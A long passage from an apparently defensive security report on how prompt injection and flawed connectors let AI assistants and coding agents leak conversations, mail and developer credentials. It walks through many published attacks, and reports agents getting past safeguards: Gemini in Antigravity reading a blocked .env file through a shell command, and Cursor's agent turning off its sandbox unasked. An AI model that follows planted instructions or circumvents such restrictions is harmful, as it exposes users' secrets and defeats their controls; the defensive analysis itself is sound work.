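An attacker could use the redirect to place the attack in a search advertisement. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes a scenario in which someone searches for Claude, clicks the top result and has private conversations stolen. The chain worked even in a basic session without connectors, tools or MCP servers, where the private data was everything the user had told Claude.

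Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw when Oasis published on 18 March 2026 and was still working on the others, according to TechNadu's *Claude.ai*.

### Two accounts and one internal service

ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers with no direct internet access. In 2026, the security firm Check Point published two ways to get data out of them.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path out of ChatGPT to the public internet. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) explains that the path used the domain name system, which computers consult to find the numerical address behind a site's name. OpenAI had restricted ordinary web requests, but name lookups could still leave. Text placed in a name reaches whoever runs the server that answers for it, so a single malicious prompt could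 leak the user's messages and uploaded files.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem. It completed the fix on 20 February. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

On 8 September, Check Point Research described a data leak path that stayed inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI let containers download software through an internal package service. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other directly, but all could reach this service and attach notes to the items stored there. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container in one account could read a note moments after a container in another account wrote it.

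The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration. After that, the victim only had to send one ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, but also collected a hidden task from the package service, carried it out and left the result there for the attacker.

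In the demonstration, the attacker obtained email data from the victim's Gmail account. The attacker did not need a stolen password or a server to receive the data, and could set new tasks through the same notes.

The victim got one clue, a small "Talked to Gmail" label that appeared with the answer after ChatGPT had already read the mail, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). OpenAI has since shut down the package service that Check Point identified. Check Point warns that other assistants may have the same kind of shared service behind separate sessions, though it demonstrated the flaw only in ChatGPT.

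### What the fixes left in place

| Case | Entry point | Data within reach | What the user did | Exit | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Work data in Copilot's context | Used Copilot normally | Web address loaded by the user's screen | Fixed, May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Gmail inbox | Asked for research on her email | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Fixed, August 2025 |
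| ZombieAgent | Email or shared file | Connected mail, files and code; chats and memories | Asked for help with Gmail, or shared the file | Choice among ready-made addresses | Fixed, December 2025 |
| Reprompt | Link to Copilot | File summaries, location | Clicked the link | Transfer to the attacker's server | Fixed, January 2026 |
| Cowork files | Document in a connected folder | Files Cowork could read | Gave access to the folder | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Reportedly partial, February 2026 |
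| Claudy Day | Link, possibly in a search advertisement | Private conversations | Clicked the link | Anthropic's file storage | Hidden instructions fixed, other flaws still open in March 2026 |
| Check Point's cross-account case | Pasted prompt, shared conversation or custom GPT | Gmail, and potentially other connected apps | Sent one ordinary message | Internal package service | Service shut down by September 2026 |

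These fixes made theft harder. An attacker who once needed a single web request to take a name out of ChatGPT later needed one for each letter, and Safe Url can now show the user the outgoing data before it is sent. But most of the fixes blocked only one particular way of sending data out. Anthropic's first fix after Claudy Day instead blocked invisible text in a link, but outsiders' text could still reach the model in other ways. None of the published accounts describes a fix that stopped the assistant from reading outsiders' text and private data in the same session, so an attacker needed only another way to send data out to complete the lethal trifecta.

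The earlier count of 96 paths for the developer was too low. If data can also leave through the provider's file storage and a shared internal service, there are six exits instead of four, which gives 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 paths. When the provider closes both, the count returns to 96, because the sources of untrusted text and private data have not changed.

Although she cannot inspect or close those two exits herself, she can reduce the private data that could leave through any exit. If she disconnects the payment service when she does not need it, the assistant can no longer fetch the customer list for an attacker, even if there is an exit that nobody has found yet.

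## How can the assistant expose a developer's keys and cloud accounts?

When the developer disconnects her mail, the assistant can no longer read it, but the key to her cloud console stays in a file on her laptop even after she removes that connection. Any program running under her user account can open the file, including a coding assistant that she allows to run commands. An attacker who copies the key can then use it from another computer without the assistant.

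### What a developer's laptop holds

Programmers need live credentials for ordinary work. The firm's booking software cannot start without a database password, so the developer keeps one on her laptop for testing. She might put it in a configuration file in the project folder, often named .env, or in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Tools for cloud services and code hosts also save credentials in her home directory so she does not have to sign in for every command.

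A coding assistant runs its commands in the developer's environment and can reach the same files. It often needs this access. For example, it cannot test the booking software without the database password. Claude Code's optional sandbox does little to limit this access, because its default settings leave most of these files readable.

Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* lists the credentials that, according to the security firm Noma Labs, an attacker could have taken from a developer's computer through a flaw in Claude Code Desktop. What a thief can do with each one depends on its scope, but these are typical uses:

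| Credential | Normal use | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| SSH private key | Logging in to servers and code hosts | Run commands on the servers, copy private code |
| AWS access key | Managing servers and storage in Amazon's cloud | Copy databases, start servers at the owner's expense |
| GitHub token | Working with code on GitHub | Read or change private code |
| npm token | Publishing packages of JavaScript code | Publish a malicious version of a package |
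| Kubernetes configuration | Managing software across many servers | Change or stop the running software |
| Docker credentials | Storing packaged software | Replace a package that the firm later runs |
| Claude sign-in token | Using a Claude account | Use the account as its owner |

A thief can use the npm token to harm people outside the firm, because anyone who installs the malicious package runs the thief's code. A flawed extension can expose many of the same keys, since extensions for Claude Desktop run without a sandbox, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports.

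### What one key opens

Suppose a developer's cloud key has administrator rights and no expiry date. If a thief copies it at 6 p.m. on Friday and the firm notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief has had 63 hours to copy the customer database and rent servers at the firm's expense. The administrator rights also let the thief create new accounts, whose keys keep working after the firm cancels the stolen one.

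Now suppose the key expires after an hour and can only read one folder of test data. The thief gets the test data, but the key stops working on Friday evening and is useless by Monday. As with a refresh token, this protects less if the thief also copies whatever the developer uses to get a new key each hour.

An Anthropic API key can also give access to more than its owner might expect. Several keys in one of Anthropic's shared workspaces can have access to the same project files, according to ETN's *Check Point löysi kriittisiä haavoittuvuuksia Anthropicin koodaustyökalusta*. One stolen key could therefore have let an attacker read, change or delete files that colleagues had stored there, as well as run up charges for using the model.

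Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, recommends that any key a coding agent can access belong to a non-production account, one that does not run the live service, with a strict spending limit. The key can still be stolen, but the loss is limited. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer repair the live booking system for the developer.

### A link that starts the assistant

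Claude Desktop has its own type of link that opens the app, much as a meeting link opens Zoom. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) describes a flaw that Oasis Security found in this feature. A link could contain a complete prompt, which the app would submit as soon as the user clicked the link. The user might see a harmless request for help with a trip, with the attacker's instructions out of view below it. In Claudy Day, an earlier Oasis attack, the user had to press send.

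The damage depended on what the user had installed. On a standard installation, the assistant could collect earlier conversations, which for a developer may include source code and details of how the firm secures its systems. According to Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code*, the researchers could send these conversations to an attacker's account through a channel from their earlier work on Claude.

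If the user had also installed a popular MCP server for file access, the same click could let the attacker run code on her computer. The attack left an instruction that took effect only when she later asked the assistant to write a file, so she would have had little reason to connect the result with the link. Code running under her account could then read the keys on her laptop without further help from the assistant.

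PromptFiction was a researcher's demonstration, and Anthropic has fixed the flaw. From version 1.1.2321, a link of this kind only fills in the message box, and the user must press send. The user can therefore catch a planted instruction if she reads the whole message before sending it. Randolph Barr, chief information security officer at the security firm Cequence, praised the response because the fix shipped before Oasis published, but he noted that the time between report and patch was not stated (SecurityBuzz, *PromptFiction Turns Claude Feature Into Attack Vector*).

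### A project file that attacks the application

Programmers often download other people's projects and may ask an assistant to review one before they use it. Claude Code Desktop has a preview pane that displays web-format files when the assistant reads or edits them. Noma Labs hid a program in one such file, a report on how much of a project's code its tests cover. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes the demonstration, in which a developer downloaded the project and asked Claude Code to review the report. The pane ran the hidden program, which could read keys on the computer and send them to an outside server. The developer saw no new permission request.

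The flaw, which Noma called SneakPeek, was in the application around the language model. The preview pane had three layers of protection, but the application displayed some files by a second method for which those layers did not work properly. The model opened the file that the developer had asked it to open and did not have to follow a planted instruction, so training it to resist prompt injection would have made no difference.

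Noma reported SneakPeek on 4 July 2026, and Anthropic rated its severity 8.7 out of 10. According to Cybersecurity360's timeline, Anthropic released a first fix on 24 July, Noma's researchers got around it, and Anthropic released the final fix on 17 August in version 1.30096.1.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that another security firm, Forever Security, tested these built-in browser previews in five coding tools and found a way past the protections of each. In Claude Desktop, Codex and Microsoft's VS Code, a file in a project could read the rest of the disk after the developer clicked one link. On Forever's own machine, the attack collected SSH keys, npm tokens and .env files. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

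Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, and both pointed to the prompt that asks a developer whether she trusts a project folder. Their reasoning is partly sound, because a developer who runs a stranger's program gives it access to her files anyway. But a developer who trusts a folder may have wanted only to look at a report. Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, says that an assistant is unusable in a project the developer does not trust, so everyone clicks "Trust" and the prompt protects nobody.

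Anthropic applied its own reasoning inconsistently. According to Help Net Security, it declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one Noma filed a day later. OpenAI had not answered Forever's report of 27 July. Until Codex and VS Code are fixed, Weizman advises teams to review the list of trusted projects on each machine and check the web-format files in those projects.

Forever found a different problem in GitHub Copilot, where a web page could control the address shown above it. The researchers displayed GitHub's sign-in address above a fake form that could have collected a password directly. GitHub fixed the problem on 13 October, before Forever filed a report.

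A trust prompt also has to come before a project's settings take effect. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), which Check Point published in February 2026, described flaws in Claude Code that let a project's configuration files run commands and steal Anthropic API keys when a developer opened the project. It showed that the project could redirect Claude Code's traffic, which carries the key, to an attacker's server before the developer answered the trust prompt. ETN reports that Anthropic now holds back that traffic until the developer confirms that she trusts the project. Anthropic fixed all the reported flaws before Check Point published.

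### A web page that misdirects a coding agent

A coding agent can also expose keys in an application without a flaw like SneakPeek, by following instructions in text that a stranger wrote. In November 2025, PromptArmor demonstrated this against Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. The user asked for help connecting to a business system, and the agent read a web page disguised as a guide. The page contained instructions, in text too small for a person to notice, to collect pieces of the user's code and the AWS keys from the project, then open a web address that included the collected code and keys.

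Antigravity had two default protections that should have stopped this, and Willison explains how both failed. The editor refused to open files that a programmer had excluded from the shared code, which usually should include any file that holds secrets, such as .env. When the editor refused to open the file, Gemini, the model behind the agent, turned to a shell command to read it. Antigravity also limited its browser to a list of approved domains, but the list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming web requests, so the attacker could collect the keys there.

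Google's page for security researchers lists data theft and code execution through Antigravity's agent as known issues it is working to fix, so researchers receive no reward for reporting them. Another researcher who found that Antigravity could leak data through images said Google classed his report as intended behaviour.

Forever found a similar escape when it tested Cursor, another code editor with an AI agent. A web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the agent asked to run it. The developer approved with one keypress, but Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not work every time. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026, three weeks after Forever reported it, but never replied to the researchers.

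When Gemini was refused a file and Cursor's agent had a command blocked, each treated the restriction as an obstacle to finishing the task. A rule that covers one tool gives little protection if the agent can reach the same file with another, and a sandbox gives little protection if the agent can turn it off. To keep a key from a misdirected agent, the operating system has to deny all of the agent's tools access to the key, or the key has to be stored where the agent can't reach it.

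The security firm Zenity showed in 2025 that the planted text can arrive in a customer's support email rather than on a page the developer visits. Many companies turn such emails into tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. When a programmer asked Cursor to look at the ticket through a Jira connection, the agent sometimes searched the project for a secret token and sent it to the attacker. The ticket disguised the request because models often refuse a plain request to steal a key.

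Cursor told Zenity that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only MCP servers that handle trusted content. That rules out most support desks, because they receive messages from strangers. Willison also thinks the advice is hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text to the model.

The AI Now Institute showed that text planted in someone else's code could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program. A hostile project can therefore attack the application, as SneakPeek did, or mislead the model. Patching the preview pane does not stop a project from misleading the model.

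### Keys behind a signed-in browser

An AI browser can reach keys that are not stored on the laptop, because it can open any site where the user is signed in. That includes a code host where someone has left a key in a private project.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026) describes tests by the security firm LayerX. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded deliberately wrong answers. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules did not apply, the puzzle's final step led it to the user's work project on GitHub, where it copied SSH credentials and passed them to the attacker. LayerX tested five browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. All six leaked the credentials, and none identified the last step as a violation of its rules.

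The credentials were in a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared, so nobody lost a real key. The attack succeeded against each of six products, which shows that it was possible in all of them but not how often it works. An agent that followed the puzzle once might refuse it on most other attempts.

LayerX reported the problem to the six vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Android Authority. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic attempted a fix that LayerX says failed, Perplexity closed the report on Comet without changing anything, and the other three companies did not respond. This account of the vendors' responses comes from LayerX, which has a commercial interest in security problems.

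The firm recommends that a browser ask the user before its agent reads from a signed-in account. That request would have interrupted the theft when the agent visited GitHub, regardless of how the agent interpreted the game. OpenAI repaired Atlas, but in August 2026 Zenity presented new flaws in Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome and the AI features of Google's and Microsoft's browsers. CTech says these flaws could let attackers steal information without the user clicking anything.

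### Agents in automated build systems

Many software teams use an automated build system, such as GitHub Actions, to test and package the code whenever somebody proposes a change. The system often needs its own credentials, for example to publish the finished software. Some teams have also added an AI agent that reviews each proposed change, which GitHub calls a pull request.

A stranger can usually open a pull request on a public project. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, showed that an attacker could use the text of a pull request to take over an AI agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked on three widely used agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot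 Agent.

The attacker put instructions in a pull request's title, a bug report or a comment, and the agent revealed API keys and access tokens. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the attacker did not need a server to receive them because GitHub served as the channel. A single job therefore had all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

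The job starts automatically, so no developer is watching for an unusual approval prompt. Removing every key from the developer's laptop wouldn't help either, because the build system stores its own keys. A team can limit the damage by giving the review agent no publishing credentials and running it separately from the job that needs them.

### Whether users hear about a fix

Automatic updates can fix a flaw before most users know it exists, but they don't protect a key that someone has already copied. The owner has to replace that key, and she will do so only if she learns that it may have been exposed.

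Security teams monitor an international catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws, each identified by a CVE number. It includes the two Claude Code flaws in Check Point's February report and an older one. *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes how the older flaw let an attacker bypass Claude Code's confirmation prompts, read a file and send its contents over the network. Users with automatic updates received the fix for that flaw without doing anything.

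Cybernews reports that a researcher accused Anthropic of quietly fixing two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox without properly telling users. The flaws could have let an attacker bypass the sandbox's network limits and steal credentials or source code. If the accusation is right, developers who relied on the sandbox had no warning that they should check their keys.

### Exposure without an attacker

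An assistant can disclose a password while doing what its user wants. If its model runs in the cloud, any password it reads goes to the company that operates the model.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a leak from November 2026. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file and instead read all of the computer's environment variables, which contained live passwords. The assistant disclosed credentials over ten sessions, including passwords for production systems and tokens for personnel software. Warnings in one session did not prevent the next disclosure, because the assistant kept no memory of them.

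The evidence for this case is weak. The article is tagged with AI Scout, a product of the security company NordLayer, and its headline relies on the assistant's admission. A model can write a convincing confession to something it has no record of, so a log of what left the computer would be better evidence. The case also doesn't show how common such disclosures are. A password sent to an AI company is less exposed than one on a public website, but the firm that owns the password no longer controls every copy and would be wise to change it.

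In a more serious kind of accident, Claude Code saves a user's password in a project file. Claude Code asks before running most shell commands, and a user tired of the prompts can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the approved command, including any password in it, as plain text in a settings file in the project folder. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro, a company that sells application security, searched public projects on GitHub and found 104,185 copies of this settings file.

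About 1 in 93 of those copies (1,122) held at least one real secret. They contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, which would have meant entering other people's systems, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The search covered only public projects, not copies in private projects or on laptops.

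Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also identified 63 organisations. One was a database company whose cloud key gave administrator access. Another file held the owner's password for a database of medical records, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*.

Claude Code tries to prevent this by telling Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore the file. That instruction is stored only on the developer's computer and isn't copied with the project to another machine. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have added the exposed files by hand. But in Apiiro's data, Claude was a co-author of the change to the file in 539 of 1,105 affected projects.

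Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem, which users had been reporting since August 2025. He recommended auto mode in place of saved permissions, then agreed with a reader that the same exposure could happen in auto mode. He also recommended the secret scanners that GitHub and other hosts provide. Apiiro tried two common scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Each flagged little more than half, and neither flagged 215 of them. Scanners look for the distinctive format of a key, so they can miss a password typed into a command, which can look like any other word.

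A developer who finds her password in a public project has to change the password, because Git keeps earlier versions of the file even after she deletes it. When Apiiro included earlier versions, shared settings files and saved chats, its total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 projects.

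## What if the connector or extension itself is flawed or malicious?

The developer reaches her cloud console through a local MCP server that somebody else wrote. In most of the attacks described so far, a stranger supplied text and a working tool carried out the resulting request. But the server itself may contain a mistake, come with a misleading description, change after she approves it, or reach her after an attacker has altered it.

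A review of the code on the day she installs it would catch only some of these problems:

| Problem | Publisher's part in it | What the review could find |
|---|---|---|
| Honest code with a flaw | Made a mistake | The flaw, if the reviewer recognises it |
| Misleading tool description | Careless or dishonest | A mismatch between description and code |
| Change after approval | Often just adding features | Nothing, because the change comes later |
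| Compromised release | Another victim | The attacker's code, but only in the altered version |

### Why a description can steer the model

The model never sees a tool's code and chooses between tools by reading their descriptions. It has to treat these descriptions as guidance, because it should follow instructions such as using a tool only for unpaid invoices. But it has no independent way to tell an honest description from a dishonest one.

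In tool poisoning, a server's publisher, or someone who has taken control of the server, puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. The description can be present from the start of every conversation and can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool, whereas a planted email has no effect until the assistant reads it. Because the model reads every server's descriptions together, text from a calendar server can change how the assistant uses the mail connector.

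According to PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, ChatGPT introduced a field in 2026 that lets a connector add general instructions to the model's context, separate from its tool descriptions. This gives connectors a more direct way to influence the model. No connector used the field in early May, and 283 did by the end of June. Most use it to help the model work with the connector. One, from a company called Aleph, has an instruction for the model to send a feedback report whenever a tool gives poor results, and PromptArmor points out that the report could include sensitive data the user was working with. The instruction may be well meant, but the user did not write it and may never see it.

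Researchers can look for misleading descriptions by comparing them with the code. Shi and colleagues did this in June 2026 with a program called DCIChecker. According to *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), DCIChecker extracts the relevant code and has a language model compare it with the description in both directions, then settle any disagreement. This can reveal actions that the description leaves out.

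However, a description can match the code and still omit important details. Huang and colleagues give the example of a tool whose description says it adds local files to a Git project, but not which folders it may take them from. DCIChecker could find no mismatch between the description and the code, and the tool could still read the developer's SSH keys.

### Three official extensions with the same mistake

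Even an extension from a trusted publisher can be flawed. *PromptJacking* (Underhill, 2025) describes a mistake that the security firm Koi found in three official Claude Desktop extensions, which connected Claude to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Each extension pasted text it received, such as a web address, into a command for the Mac's scripting system without checking it. If the text contained another command, the Mac ran that too.

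An attacker could exploit the flaw through a web page. If the user asked an ordinary question, Claude might read the attacker's page while looking for the answer. Instructions on the page could lead Claude to pass harmful text to the extension, and the attacker's code would then run on the user's computer. That code could steal SSH keys, AWS credentials or passwords saved in the browser.

For the attack to work, both the model and the extension had to fail. The extension's flaw resembles SQL injection and can be fixed in a similar way. Anthropic rated the flaws 8.9 out of 10 for severity and patched them.

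These extensions run without a sandbox, so approving a call to open a web page does not confine the extension's program to web pages. The program normally gets the rights of the user who starts it, which are enough to read her keys. Underhill describes the extensions as having full system privileges, but this overstates the usual case, because the program does not normally get an administrator's rights.

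### A calendar invitation that runs a program

In February 2026, the security firm LayerX described an attack in which every extension works as its author intended. According to TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware*, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's description. When the victim later asks Claude to check her latest events and take care of them, Claude reads the instructions and uses another extension, which can run commands, to download and start the attacker's program.

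LayerX rated the problem's severity 10 out of 10. It said the problem affected about 50 extensions and that Anthropic had not fixed it. Anthropic replied that users choose which local servers to install and what permissions to give them, so the resulting security depends on those choices.

That argument is partly sound. A user who installs a tool for running commands has agreed that Claude may run commands. Without such a tool, the invitation could not start a program, and a user who read an approval prompt before each command could stop the attack. LayerX gave little weight in its score to these conditions or to the victim's unusually open-ended request.

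But Anthropic's reply assumes that the user agreed to the combination. She approved a calendar connection and a command tool separately, and was not told either time that a stranger's invitation might lead to a command. The tools' developers could not have warned her either, because neither knew what else she had installed. Anthropic's application has the list of connections, the permission settings and the full conversation, so Anthropic is much better placed than she is to spot a dangerous combination. Since Anthropic designs extensions to install in a few clicks, it should not leave that work to the user.

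### Servers that do not check who is calling

When the developer signs in to a service through an MCP server, the server often keeps her authorisation for later calls. It should then check that those calls come from her assistant. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to check "caller identity confusion". If an attacker's program can reach such a server, it can send a tool call that the server will carry out with her authorisation. The attacker does not need her token or a planted instruction, and the attack does not involve her assistant's model.

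The researchers collected 6,137 servers written in Python or JavaScript. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, traced each server's code from where it received a tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, and looked for a check on that particular call. When the code was inconclusive, the program started the server and tried the call. The researchers classed 2,846 of the servers (46.4%) as insecure.

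The share of insecure servers may be higher among those that could be classified. The breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers and 2,846 insecure ones, which add up to 5,400 rather than 6,137. Of those 5,400, 52.7% are insecure.

In tests on sampled projects, the program missed 7.7% of authorisation checks in Python and 9.9% in JavaScript, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. Missed checks can make a secure server look insecure, so they would tend to raise the count. "About half" is a safer summary than either percentage.

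Popular servers were no more likely to be secure. GitHub users can star projects they find useful or interesting. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars, only 23 were secure.

The study counted servers with missing checks, and the number that an outsider could exploit is probably smaller. The study assumes that the user has already signed in and that the attacker can send calls to the server. A local server that communicates only with the assistant that started it is much harder to reach, but the researchers tested such servers through a proxy that made them callable.

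The researchers' separate review of 87 popular MCP-related projects comes closer to measuring practical danger. Eight of the projects (9%) had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Other researchers had already reported two of the eight.

### Servers that read the wrong files

A server that correctly identifies its caller may still open a file unrelated to its purpose. Huang, Tang and colleagues looked for this problem in October 2026. From 21,097 servers listed in nine registries, they were able to start and classify 4,806 that run locally. Of these, 787 (16.4%) appeared to handle files even though their main purpose was something else.

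The 16.4% figure is a starting point for investigation and does not measure how many servers are vulnerable. A language model judged both the servers' purposes and their abilities, and nobody has measured how accurate it was at this step. Many of the servers also have a good reason to use files, such as saving a user's preferences.

The evidence is better for two later steps, which the researchers checked against hand-labelled samples. In a sample of 300 tools, the program that looked for tools reaching beyond their narrow purpose raised one false alarm and missed six real cases. In a sample of 297 findings, the program that looked for faulty checks on file locations raised seven false alarms and missed one real case.

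They then confirmed 150 cases by running the tools. For each case, they placed a fake credential outside the folders that the tool needed and made three calls:

1. A harmful call without a sandbox had to expose the fake credential. In 136 cases the tool returned it word for word, and in the other 14 the researchers relied on other evidence, such as a changed file.
2. A normal call inside a sandbox had to work.
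3. The harmful call, repeated inside the sandbox, had to fail.

These 150 cases are real flaws, but they do not show how common such flaws are across all servers, because the researchers selected which candidates to test. The tests also began with the harmful call, so they do not show how often an attacker could persuade a model to make it. A case counted only if the sandbox stopped the call, so the 150 cases cannot show how often a sandbox would fail.

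Anthropic's Git server had two flaws of this kind. One allowed a tool call to turn any folder the user could write to into a Git project, including the folder that holds her SSH keys. Other Git tools could then display the folder's contents. The second flaw allowed a call to add files from outside the project. Version 2025.9.25 removed the tool with the first flaw, and version 2026.1.14 fixed the second. In both cases, the calls would have looked like routine Git work to a user approving them.

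### How many connectors changed their permissions?

A review of a server's code applies only to the version reviewed. The operator of a hosted connector can change it without installing anything on the user's computer. In July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab.ru reported in a headline that the permissions of a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed in six weeks without warning.

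The headline is narrower than PromptArmor's finding, which was that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) had changed in some way. Most of the changes PromptArmor lists were not permission changes. They include 1,686 new tools, 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions and 664 tools that began to accept different inputs.

Connectors requested only 86 new permission scopes, so at most 3.4% of the connectors requested any. The true share is lower because some added several at once, such as the finance company Brex's, which added 16.

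But a connector can become more dangerous without requesting a new scope. If the developer originally approved broad enough permissions, the connector's operator can add a tool that uses them, and the service doesn't need to show the developer the sign-in page again. PromptArmor found 21 read-only connectors that later gained tools to create, edit or delete data. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools, none of which could delete or overwrite data, to 24, four of which could. Google Drive's connector gained tools for deleting, sharing and overwriting files.

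The study's title makes the pace sound more alarming than it is. One change every nine minutes adds up to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or fewer than three per connector. Many were probably improvements that users wanted. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, and published no error rates for its count.

SecurityLab.ru also reports PromptArmor's finding that 189 of 487 Claude connectors could pass requests to another AI provider. For instance, a search for a meeting through Zoom's connector might go to outside models that Zoom uses. A firm that has checked how Anthropic handles its data may know nothing about these other companies, and Anthropic's setting for where data is processed does not apply to them.

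### A poisoned release of a genuine extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker distributed a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension through the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, calls it a supply chain attack, one that reached its victims through a supplier they trusted. Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that the extension was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor says up to 5,000 users were affected.

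The malicious code was added to what otherwise looked like the normal extension, and it ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, the code sent the attacker details of the computer and its user, along with the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys, tokens or passwords. A name alone can reveal that a computer holds an AWS key, which would help the attacker decide which victims to pursue first.

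The malware also tried to give the attacker lasting access. It added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys allowed to log in and opened a connection through which the attacker could reach the computer. The key worked only if the computer accepted SSH logins. Turning those on requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows computers, and on Macs a bug often made the malware skip that step anyway. The user's ordinary rights were enough to add the key, send the data and restart the malware after a reboot.

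Researchers disagree about where else the attacker distributed the extension. Phorion, the macOS security firm that discovered it, said it found the malicious version on Open VSX, a public marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security says the malicious listing was instead in Cursor's own marketplace. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) examines the registry records behind the early claims.

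Open VSX and Cursor's own marketplace are easy to confuse. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, Open VSX became the default library for Cursor's marketplace in June 2025. Cursor has confirmed that its own marketplace carried the malicious version, but the claim about Open VSX is not settled.

A malicious extension posing as Claude Code and distributed through Cursor does not appear to have come from Anthropic's systems. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which analysed the code, said Anthropic had confirmed there was no breach of its systems. Microsoft found no malicious copy in its own extension marketplace or on npm. Cursor identified two malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313.

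Checking the publisher's name can help against an imitation, such as the fake programming extension behind the $500,000 cryptocurrency theft that SC Media describes. It would not have protected Cursor's users, because in Sharma's account the October listing was the official one. Sharma adds that automatic updates and AI agents increasingly install such software without a person choosing it. Automatic updates, which had delivered fixes for Claude Code's earlier flaws, could in this case deliver the attack.

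It is unclear how the attacker altered the listing, but they may have used a stolen publishing token. In October 2025 the Eclipse Foundation revoked several publishing tokens after the security firm Wiz found that developers had accidentally exposed them. The Hacker News' *Eclipse Foundation Revokes Leaked Open VSX Tokens Following Wiz Discovery* (2025) reports that an outsider could have used them to publish or modify extensions. Open VSX responded by making its tokens expire sooner and scanning extensions when developers publish them.

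Cursor removed the malicious extension, temporarily closed its marketplace, replaced its keys and had the attacker's server taken offline. Uninstalling the extension isn't enough, because it leaves the malware's startup scripts behind. Cursor tells users who installed either version to look for an entry labelled "svc-telemetry" in their list of authorised SSH keys, isolate any affected computer and consider rebuilding it. They should also use a different, trusted computer to replace every credential that the affected one could reach. The malware sent only the names of those credentials, but an attacker who logged in through the backdoor could have read the values too.

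## How does stolen access become account takeover?

The attacks described so far can give a thief a single contract, a copy of a token or the use of a whole account. The harm depends on how often the thief can return and whether the owner can cut off their access.

### One message, one token, one account

If an attacker plants an email that makes the developer's assistant send them a contract, the attacker gets only that contract. To get another, the attacker has to attack again, and by then the provider may have blocked the method used to send the first one out.

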